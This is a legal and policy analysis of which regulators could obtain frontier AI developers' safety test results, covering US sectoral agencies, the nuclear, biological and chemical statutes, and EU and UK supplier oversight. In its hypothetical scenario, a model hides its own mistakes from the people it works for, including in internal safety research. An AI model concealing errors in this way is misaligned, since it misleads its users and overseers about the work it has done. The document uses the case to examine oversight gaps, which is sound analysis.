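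Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat had asked the agencies to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism so that examiners would have more freedom to deal with these risks. Scrapping the limits would give examiners more leverage over a bank with weak defenses, but it would not extend their authority to AI developers.

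### Credit unions and small banks

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises federal credit unions, has no equivalent power over suppliers. Congress gave it such power until 2001 to deal with the year 2000 computer problem. GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider granting the authority, and reported in 2025 that Congress had not done so, even though credit unions increasingly rely on outside companies for AI.

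As a result, two regulators could learn different things about the same product. If a community bank and a credit union both bought an AI tool for sorting loan applications, the bank's supervisor could examine the supplier's service, but the NCUA would have to work through the credit union. The credit union's contract might allow the NCUA to audit the supplier. Some financial regulators told the Treasury that contract rights may be less effective than a statute, and a small credit union may not be able to negotiate them.

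Small banks have a similar bargaining problem, although their supervisors have the legal power. In November 2025 the OCC asked for public comments on the difficulties community banks face with their core service providers, the companies that run their main account systems. A bank that depends on one of these companies may get whichever AI model the company builds in.

### Supplier oversight in the EU and the UK

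The European Union and the United Kingdom choose which suppliers to oversee based on how much the financial system depends on them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate critical technology suppliers. A lead authority can then demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to provide information, the authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

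The EU's first list of designated suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, the EU had designated parts of some AI developers. It did so because of their importance as technology suppliers, not because of their models' capabilities.

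In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then gather information from the company and make rules for its services to financial firms. Their rules, in force since January 2025, require designated companies to test whether those services could continue through severe but plausible disruption. The American Act does not expressly include a power to require new tests. But in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company. It is unclear whether an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has since been added to either list.

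Designation would make it easier for European supervisors to demand answers from a developer, because they would not have to decide whether each use of its model was clerical or statistical. They would still look mainly for risks to financial services, so a test of how the model behaves during a cyberattack on a bank would be relevant, but not a test of whether it can help make a pathogen.

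## Nuclear, biological and chemical statutes as a route to frontier models

Frontier developers run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. An agency that regulates cars, medical devices or banks would have trouble demanding the results.

Three federal laws deal directly with weapons hazards, covering nuclear secrets, dangerous pathogens and chemical weapons. An agency relying on one of them would have to show that the law's wording covers the model or something the model produces, but it would not first have to find a regulated product or institution.

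| Law | Main agencies | What they can inspect or demand | Likelihood of use for AI oversight (2024 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Department of Energy; Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Documents and testimony from anyone, by subpoena; inspections of licensed nuclear activities and certain research | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Department of Health and Human Services; Department of Agriculture | Inspections of people and organizations that hold, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins | Unlikely |
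| Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act | Commerce Department; Department of Justice | Declarations from, and inspections of, plants that handle certain chemicals | Unlikely |

The estimates come from the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum, which covers existing authorities in eleven sections, ordered from most to least useful. The Atomic Energy Act comes seventh, the chemical weapons law tenth and the Select Agent Program last.

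The Institute's short answer to whether existing law could support full tracking and licensing of frontier AI was "no", because it thought the executive branch should almost never create such a large licensing program without Congress. It also chose to list too many authorities rather than too few, including some that it expected no agency to use.

Still, a law too weak to support licensing might let an agency ask what a developer's tests found.

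### The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the best candidate because it controls information, which is what a language model produces. The Act and its 1946 predecessor are the only US statutes that set up a program to restrict the spread of information, according to *Security Classification of Information*.

The Act protects "Restricted Data". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition does not depend on who produced the data or how. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists.

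The Department of Energy (DOE) has government-wide authority over Restricted Data. Its rules apply to any person who generates information that might qualify, including a company with no government contract. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. Under 10 CFR § 1045.90, DOE must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. The public could therefore learn that DOE had classified something without learning that an AI model had produced it.

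#### Whether a model or its answers could be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model's answer could be Restricted Data if it reveals something the government still keeps secret, even if the model pieced it together entirely from published papers. They also think the weights of an openly released model could qualify if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would qualify.

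They rely on *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. According to *Born secret*, the case later ended as moot, without a definitive ruling.

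The case is a useful precedent for the idea that a combination of public facts can be secret, but it is weaker support for restricting a whole model. Officials had read Morland's article and could identify the passages that worried them, whereas a model can produce an unlimited number of answers, nearly all of them unrelated to weapons.

#### What DOE could demand from a developer

The Atomic Energy Act refers throughout to the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists. DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now hold its powers. Section 2201 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code authorizes them to conduct investigations that help them exercise any authority under the Act, and to subpoena "any person" to testify or produce documents.

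DOE could argue that it needs a developer's records of testing a model on nuclear topics to decide whether the model's answers contain Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think either agency could issue a subpoena if it suspected a model of disclosing sensitive nuclear information. This is probably the strongest basis in any of the three laws for obtaining a developer's test results, although no agency seems to have tried it. It would not cover tests involving pathogens or cyberattacks.

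The subpoena power is also limited to existing documents and testimony, so DOE could not use it to order a new test or to try out the model itself. The power to require regular reports and carry out inspections applies only to licensed nuclear activities and certain kinds of research, so it would not normally cover an AI developer's offices.

#### Stopping a release

DOE would have more leverage if it could threaten to keep a model off the market. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2280, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to engage" in a violation of the Atomic Energy Act. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a more ambitious plan. DOE would issue rules stating that models that fail certain safety criteria can probably produce Restricted Data, and those models would then need permits under DOE's existing system for access to such data.

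The Institute doubts this would happen, partly because a court might treat the permits as a prior restraint (a government ban on speech before publication). The First Amendment makes such bans very hard to justify.

The other difficulty is proving what the developer knew. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section makes it a crime to disclose the data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use the data in that way. The maximum penalty for disclosure with only "reason to believe" is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The section lists a "model" among the things that might contain Restricted Data, by which Congress presumably meant a physical one, since the list also includes sketches and instruments.

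Zhang and Henderson think developers' own warnings could supply the "reason to believe". In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real risks from models in areas including nuclear weapons. But a general warning about future models is poor evidence that a company expected a particular model to reveal a particular secret. A failed test of that model would be much better evidence.

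A developer that sells to the government may face a stricter rule. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* section makes it an offense for a current or former contractor of any federal agency to knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, if the contractor has reason to believe that the data is restricted. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone was likely to misuse the data, but they would have to show that the company communicated it "knowingly", which is difficult if a chatbot wrote the answer and no employee read it.

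Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may give the federal government exclusive authority over nuclear information, and so override parts of state laws on AI and weapons. If they are right, the Act could prevent states from requiring nuclear safety tests even though it does not require any itself.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

Congress created the legal basis for the current Select Agent Program in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill. The U.S. Code's section on *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to keep a list of them. The Department of Agriculture has a similar role for threats to animals and plants.

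To work with a listed agent, a laboratory must register, meet security rules and accept inspections. An AI developer that holds no listed agents does not have to register. If it opened a biology laboratory and obtained one, inspectors could examine how it stored the agent, but that would not entitle them to its model's test results.

To cover a model, HHS would have to rely on the statute's requirement, reproduced by FindLaw, for "safeguard and security measures to prevent access to such agents and toxins" for terrorism or other crimes. HHS could argue that a model gives criminals access to a pathogen if it helps them make one. On that reading, a rule requiring developers to test their models and report the results would be a security measure.

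The Institute discusses a similar argument about companies that make DNA to order. A journal article proposed that HHS use the same phrase to require these companies to check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. The argument is stronger for DNA companies than for AI developers, because a DNA company could ship a customer part of a listed agent, while a developer supplies only information.

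The surrounding text also supports a narrow reading. The phrase appears in a subsection headed "Regulation of transfers of listed agents and toxins", which HHS has used only to regulate transfers between organizations. "Such agents" also refers to agents on the list, so the law might not cover tests of whether a model could help design a new one. According to the Institute, however, one HHS office seems to believe that the program lets it regulate new synthetic pathogens.

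The Institute expected courts to reject an AI licensing system that rested on this phrase alone. A rule that only required developers to report test results would be less drastic, but HHS would still need to persuade a court that "access" to a pathogen includes advice about it. The Institute also thought HHS lacked the staff and expertise to oversee general-purpose models, though HHS might be able to oversee specialized ones for tasks such as drug discovery and gene editing.

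### The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act

The 1998 Act puts an international ban on chemical weapons into US law. The Commerce Department collects declarations from chemical plants, accompanies international inspectors who visit them, and licenses some chemical trade. The Institute points out that Commerce's licensing rules do not cover tools that somebody else could use to make a weapon. An AI model would be such a tool, so Commerce has no obvious basis in those rules for demanding test results from its developer.

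The Act's criminal ban is broader. Nobody may knowingly make or possess a chemical weapon, or "assist or induce, in any way," another person to do so. The government can also sue to stop someone from preparing to break this ban. It could argue that a developer assists weapon makers by releasing a model that would be useful to them.

"In any way" is broad enough to include advice from a chatbot, but "knowingly" is a serious obstacle because a developer usually knows only that some customers may misuse its model, not that a particular customer is building a weapon. The Institute found no precedent for a civil suit to block a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 has a similar ban and the same problem, and its narrower wording on assistance covers only help to "a foreign state or any organization".

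A lawsuit could still produce testing data, because each side in a civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other. The government might then see a developer's chemical tests in full. But it would first need enough evidence to bring a plausible case, and the best evidence would probably be the test results it was trying to get.

Laws that make liability depend on what a company knew can also discourage testing. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, but only one tested its model and recorded the danger. That company has created evidence that it knew, while the other can say it did not. A testing requirement for both would remove the second company's advantage, but none of these three laws clearly imposes one.

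### Nuclear testing by agreement

DOE has helped test frontier models without using any of these powers. In April 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to check whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

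After a year of this work, the two organizations began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than, say, nuclear energy or medicine. It wrote the list so that it could legally share it with Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
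3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, so that it did not have to show NNSA its customers' conversations.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic made improvements.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter much more. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

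Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of its real traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported, and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

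#### Why developers need the department

NNSA has influence because it knows things that developers don't. If a model answers a question about nuclear weapons, the developer's staff may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct or whether it is still secret. Outside experts who can tell may be committing a crime if they share what they know with the staff. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes it as inherently difficult to determine whether frontier models could substantially increase nuclear risks.

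A developer that wants a reliable nuclear test therefore has good reason to let NNSA try its model. It also has a legal reason, since NNSA can warn it about answers that might contain Restricted Data before the public sees them. HHS and the Commerce Department have less to offer because most biology and chemistry research is unclassified, so developers can hire outside specialists to judge their models' answers.

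This influence works only on companies that want the department's help. A developer can decline to take part, or release a model before NNSA finishes. Zhang and Henderson add that informal contacts may suit a few large developers, but smaller ones need a clear process for getting a government evaluation. They consider this especially urgent for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the weights after people download them.

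Secrecy also limits what anyone else can learn from the testing. Anthropic published accuracy figures for the classifier but not the results of NNSA's red-teaming. A bank or hospital considering Claude would learn little about the model from knowing that NNSA had tested it.

### Changes since the 2024 memorandum

The Institute's July 2024 memorandum ranked the Defense Production Act first, but the duty to report red-teaming results under that Act ended in January 2025. The government lost a mandatory source of test results and now relies more on cooperation. The three weapons laws still do not expressly cover AI models, and courts no longer defer to an agency's broad reading of an old statute.

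The Trump administration has encouraged DOE's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, to work with frontier AI companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* traces this effort to the AI Action Plan and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, both from 2025. The laboratories may learn a good deal about the models they use, but they would do so as the developers' partners, not as their regulators.

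The government also started a voluntary program for testing models in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, has a key role in it, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, so it is unclear from that account whether any major developer had refused.

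## One general-purpose model under four regulators

Suppose an AI developer finishes training a frontier model in January and releases it in April. In between, it tests the model for dangerous capabilities and records three findings:

- Weapons assistance: after repeated prompting, the model gave useful help with one step in making a nerve agent.
- Deception: in 2% of long tasks, the model hid a mistake from the person it was working for.
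- Cyberattack: the model broke into a simulated company network in 40 of 100 attempts.

The developer sells model access to a San Francisco robotaxi company, a medical device maker and a bank. It also runs a public chatbot on the same model. A regulator's chance of learning about the three findings depends on which of these uses it oversees.

### The robotaxi

The robotaxi company uses the model to interpret camera images and help choose the car's path. The California DMV would get evidence first, because the company needs a permit before it can run cars without a driver. The company would have to describe its safety case, and the DMV could ask for more before deciding. The company can hand over only what it has, which could include the developer's test results on road scenes if its contract entitles it to them.

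NHTSA would normally learn about the model only after a crash, from the robotaxi company's report. It could then send questions directly to the developer, because the vehicle statute covers "any person".

The deception finding could be relevant to a crash. If the model misread a lane as clear and then falsely reported a camera failure to a remote assistant, NHTSA would have good reason to ask how often the model conceals its mistakes. The agency could also ask whether outsiders can take control of the model. It would struggle to justify demanding the network break-in results, and the nerve agent finding has nothing to do with road safety.

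### The diagnostic product

The device maker's software reads a patient's scans and records and names the most likely disease. Before the first sale, the FDA would see test results, all from the device maker. They would cover the finished product, including its accuracy and cybersecurity.

The developer could send the FDA its own results through the proposed master file, but would not have to. If it left out the deception finding, the FDA might still learn of the problem from the device maker's tests. At a rate of 2%, a test of 300 cases would contain about six hidden mistakes, though the rate might be quite different for a short medical task. The maker would find these mistakes only if it compared the software's explanations with what the software had done.

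The other two findings would probably stay with the developer. They have no bearing on whether the software diagnoses patients accurately, and in a 510(k) review the FDA may request only what it needs to compare the new device with the earlier one.

### The bank

The bank uses the model to check loan applications against pay slips and write a summary for the loan officer. The bank does not need an agency's approval first, but an examiner could ask at any time for its tests, its contract with the developer and anything the developer has sent it.

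If the bank handles 5,000 applications a month and the 2% rate applies, about 100 of those files would contain a hidden mistake. The examiner could ask whether the bank had checked a sample of summaries against the original pay slips. A bank that had relied on the model's description of its own work would probably have missed these mistakes.

The agency would have to use the Bank Service Company Act to see the developer's records. Checking pay slips is probably a covered service, so the agency would have an arguable case for obtaining the deception results, a doubtful one for the break-in results and almost none for the nerve agent finding.

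### The chatbot

The developer sells the chatbot directly to the public, so a regulator would not have to go through another company. But a general chatbot is not a vehicle or a bank, and it is a medical device only if the developer intends it for a medical purpose. None of the four regulators would have a clear right to any of the three findings.

If the developer launched a version of the model for diagnosing illness, the developer would become a device maker. It would then have to give the FDA the same evidence as any other device maker, but only about that device.

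Two agencies outside the four might do better. The FTC could order the developer to describe its testing, as it did with companion chatbots. The Department of Energy could subpoena records of the model's nuclear-related tests, but not the nerve agent results, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. Sectoral regulators are therefore least likely to see the nerve agent finding, the most alarming of the three.

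### The four regulators compared

This table answers the five questions for each regulator and adds a row on the model's developer:

| | NHTSA | California DMV | FDA | Federal bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the power cover? | Companies named in the crash order; any person, for specific questions | Companies that seek or hold a permit | Device makers | Banks, and outside companies that perform certain services for them |
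| What must the company produce? | Crash reports; existing test records in an investigation | Safety case description, crash reports, mileage and certain failures | Performance tests, data sources, software documents and labeling | Any record of the bank's affairs, including model tests |
| When? | After a crash or during an investigation | Before a permit, then while the company holds it | Before sale, with incident reports afterward | At any time, usually in periodic examinations |
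| What follows a refusal? | Daily penalties or a court order | No permit, restrictions or suspension | No authorization to sell | A subpoena, a poor rating or an enforcement order |
| Who may see the result? | The public, apart from redactions | The DMV; the public has seen mileage and disengagement figures | The FDA; the public sees summaries | The agency and the bank, as a rule |
| How could it reach the model's developer? | Direct questions related to vehicle safety | Through the permit holder | Through the device maker, or a voluntary file | Through the bank, or by examining a covered service |

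In each case, the main duty falls on the company that sells or uses the finished product. A regulator can get information from the model's developer in three ways:

- By contract: The customer passes on whatever the developer has agreed to share, which may be only a published summary.
- Because the developer is a supplier: NHTSA can question it about the driving system, and a bank supervisor may be able to examine its service. The agency can ask only about matters connected with the vehicle or the service.
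- Because the developer enters the regulated market: A developer that ran its own robotaxis would need the same permits as any other operator. This would not open all its files, however. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google, but Waymo's crash reports do not cover tests of Google's chatbot.

### What no sectoral agency sees

The largest gap in the regulators' powers concerns models that a developer uses only internally. From January to April, the imagined developer's staff could use the new model to write software and run experiments, with no customers involved. If the model hid mistakes in the company's own safety research, or a thief copied its weights, none of the four regulators would be entitled to a report. The developer could keep using the model this way for years and never release it.

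The Atomic Energy Act may be an exception. Its definition of secret nuclear data does not depend on a sale, so the Department of Energy might be able to subpoena the results of nuclear-related tests on an unreleased model.

A regulator may have to wait even after the model is released. The robotaxi company would need time to adapt the model and complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before the DMV would consider a deployment permit. If the company applied the following January, the DMV would receive its first safety case a year after the developer finished the model, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

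Independent researchers can't easily fill the gap. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that researchers and regulators can buy cars and medical devices, take them apart and test them, but cannot reproduce the largest AI models in their own laboratories. Hadfield concludes that governments know little about how these models work beyond what the companies have volunteered.

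Regulators could also miss a fault that affects several industries. Suppose an update makes the model more likely to overlook the last item in a long input. A robotaxi might then miss a cyclist at the edge of an image, the diagnostic software might miss the newest blood test, and the bank's summaries might leave out an applicant's most recent debt. NHTSA, the FDA and a bank examiner might each see one unexplained error. The developer could connect the errors if its customers reported them, but no sectoral agency has the job of doing so.

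### Whether an agency could stretch its statute

An agency that wants the missing results could read its existing statute more broadly. For 40 years, courts made this easier through *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. If a statute was ambiguous, a court would accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the court preferred another.

The Supreme Court ended that practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court held 6–2 that courts must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to the agency simply because a statute is ambiguous. If the Federal Reserve said that writing loan summaries was "similar" to bookkeeping, a judge would now have to decide whether that was the best reading of the Bank Service Company Act.

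Agencies still win more often than they lose. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them (57%), compared with more than 70% in studies of *Chevron* cases. The results varied with how the court approached the statute:

- An earlier ruling had already settled the meaning: agencies won all 5 cases.
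- Congress had left the agency some discretion: agencies won 16 of 18.
- The term was ambiguous and the court chose the best reading itself: agencies won 27 of 49.
- The court found the term unambiguous: agencies won 4 of 19.

These figures are only a rough guide to a dispute over AI, because the sample includes cases about terms such as "crime of child abuse" and agencies may have become more careful about which readings they defend. But the pattern suggests that an agency should rely on wording that gives it a choice. NHTSA may order reports that help it carry out the vehicle safety chapter, so it has some room to judge what would help. An agency has less room with the words "device" and "similar functions", because a court can decide for itself what they mean.

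#### The laboratory test case

The FDA lost a case of this kind in 2025. For decades it had mostly declined to enforce device rules against tests that a laboratory develops and runs itself. In May 2024 it issued a rule to regulate these tests as devices, at an estimated cost of $12.6 billion to $79 billion over 20 years.

On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. The judge held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory test is a professional service that uses such products. For example, an X-ray machine is a device, but a radiologist who reads the X-ray provides a service. The judge also noted that the FDA had not claimed authority over these tests for well over a decade after Congress passed the 1976 device law. The government did not appeal.

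Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* under *Chevron*, and suggests that companies could use the court's reasoning in future disputes over AI in health care.

An AI developer might argue that its model provides a service when it answers a medical question. This argument is weaker than the laboratories' because the judge's examples all involved a trained professional, and because Congress, by excluding some software from the definition of a device, has shown that it regards other software as one. The history could be a bigger problem for the FDA. The agency has said that foundation models are not generally intended for use as devices, so suddenly claiming authority over all of them would look like another reversal. Goodwin and Holm found that a few courts had counted a departure from past practice against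 an agency.

#### The major questions doctrine

An agency with a plausible reading of its statute may also have to overcome the major questions doctrine. Courts applying the doctrine doubt that Congress used vague wording to give the executive branch a power of vast economic and political importance, so they look for clear authorization. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over coal plants, and in 2023 to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

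The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent decision on the major questions doctrine appears to be *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. The Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority said ordinary methods of interpretation were enough.

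Legal scholars disagree slightly about how much of the doctrine is left. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), law professor Ronald Levin argues that it may prove less important than it had seemed, because nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided the case differently without it. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity finds that most justices would still apply it, if at all, only to a claim of power that meets three conditions:

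1. It is unheralded, meaning that the government has not used the statute this way before.
2. It would transform the agency's role.
3. It has great economic and political significance.

After a crash, NHTSA could ask the imagined developer for the model's test results on road scenes. The details of the request would be new, but NHTSA has asked companies about their tests for years, so the doctrine should not apply.

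At the other extreme, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) might require a license for every frontier model, on the theory that a model gives people "access" to dangerous pathogens. HHS has never used its pathogen law this way. Requiring one would make a health department a regulator of the whole AI industry, and billions of dollars in sales could depend on its decisions. This demand would probably meet all three conditions.

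HHS could also limit its request to the results of biology tests that developers have already run. If ten developers each spent $2 million a year on the paperwork, the total would be $20 million a year, far less than $430 billion. On Sarinsky's reading, the doctrine probably would not apply. But Justice Gorsuch has argued that political significance alone can be enough, and Sarinsky notes that some lower courts have applied the doctrine based on significance alone.

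Even if HHS escaped the doctrine, it would still need a judge to accept its reading of "access", so *Loper Bright* is likely to be the greater obstacle for modest requests. In a related point about the White House's June 2026 order on frontier models, Just Security said courts would quickly stop any attempt at mandatory permits that lacked a plausible basis in statute.

An agency would also need the president's support. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court let the president fire a member of the FTC without the misconduct or neglect that the statute required. The ruling applies broadly to agency leaders whom similar laws had protected, according to Reason's *Here are some ways SCOTUS can constrain federal agencies* (2026). A president can now more easily replace officials who demand AI tests against the president's wishes, and can also appoint people willing to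 try such a demand.

### Existing regulators or a general one

People who think existing regulators are sufficient often argue this about their own industry, as AdvaMed did for medical devices in 2025 and Patrick Harker did for banking in 2026. If they are right, a new AI regulator that also reviewed diagnostic software and lending models would duplicate work, and a device maker might have to satisfy two agencies that define an adequate test differently.

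In 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposed a new federal "choke point" for frontier models, warning that whichever administration inherited it would use it as a political tool. The institute preferred voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024. Without any new law, developers could give CAISI a few weeks with any model with materially new capabilities.

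Hadfield argues that regulating products and uses is no longer enough. That approach suited earlier AI systems, which were built for one task, such as distinguishing malignant tumors from benign ones. A general-purpose model has almost unlimited uses, and its developer may not know what it can do. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, where governments regulate both the supply and the appliances that use it, such as toasters and lamps. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because engineers know how to measure whether an electricity supply is safe but have no comparable standard for a model.

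Hadfield's remedy, first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, is a national registry of frontier models. To deploy a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government, in confidence:

- how much computing power and data it used in training, and how many parameters the model has
- where the training data came from
- which tests it ran on the model's behavior and safety
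- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

The registry would not require any particular test or set a pass mark, but incomplete or fraudulent disclosure would bring penalties. Commercial buyers would also face penalties for using an unregistered model. The bank in the earlier example would have to check the registration before sending the model any pay slips.

The registry would be much better at obtaining the three findings than the four sectoral regulators, because the developer would have to disclose all of them without anyone showing a connection to a car, a patient or a loan. It might still miss a model that the developer keeps in-house, since the duty to register would begin with deployment. Hadfield treats checks on a business's purely internal use as an open design question.

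The duplication argument is strong for tests of finished products. The FDA already checks whether diagnostic software finds disease, and a second agency would add little. The argument is much weaker for tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, because no sectoral regulator routinely reviews those tests. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues took a middle position in 2024, making more than 80 recommendations for using existing powers over AI but saying that new legislation would still be necessary.

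The James Madison Institute's concern about political misuse applies more to the government's power to suspend a model's registration under Hadfield's plan than to its collection of test results. Suspension, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch", would stop a model's use almost immediately, and an administration could abuse that power against a company it disliked. A registry that only collected test results would be harder to abuse, but the government could do less about an alarming result.

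In 2026 the US government's leverage over frontier releases came from export controls and a framework for those releases, rather than from any sectoral agency. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the use of export controls as a misuse of those laws, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only".

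#### Expertise and staffing

Regulators also need staff who can interpret the results. An FDA reviewer can judge a study of collapsed lungs but may not know whether 40 successful break-ins in 100 attempts is alarming, or whether the developer made the simulated network too easy to break into. Bank supervisors and HHS are also short of specialists, according to Richards and the Institute for Law & AI.

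Hiring specialists at every agency would be expensive. If reviewing the tests for one frontier model takes five people three months, and developers release ten such models a year, a single body would need 12 or 13 full-time specialists. Four regulators each doing the same reviews would need 50 in total, and all four would be competing with AI companies to hire them.

A single body would also lack some expertise. Its cyberattack experts might not notice that a test set contained too few portable X-rays, or that a lending model failed on one broker's customers. It would be sensible for one specialist team to examine the model and for sectoral regulators to examine each product built on it. CAISI could be that team, and Hadfield hopes that the registry's staff would develop similar expertise.

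Sectoral regulators would benefit only if the team could share what it learned. If it told the bank supervisors about the 2% deception rate, they could ask that every bank using the model check its summaries. But a developer that volunteers for testing can ask for confidentiality as a condition, and Hadfield's registry would keep disclosures within the government. Congress or the agencies would have to decide which regulators could see them, and whether a regulator could warn the companies it supervises without revealing the developer's secrets.
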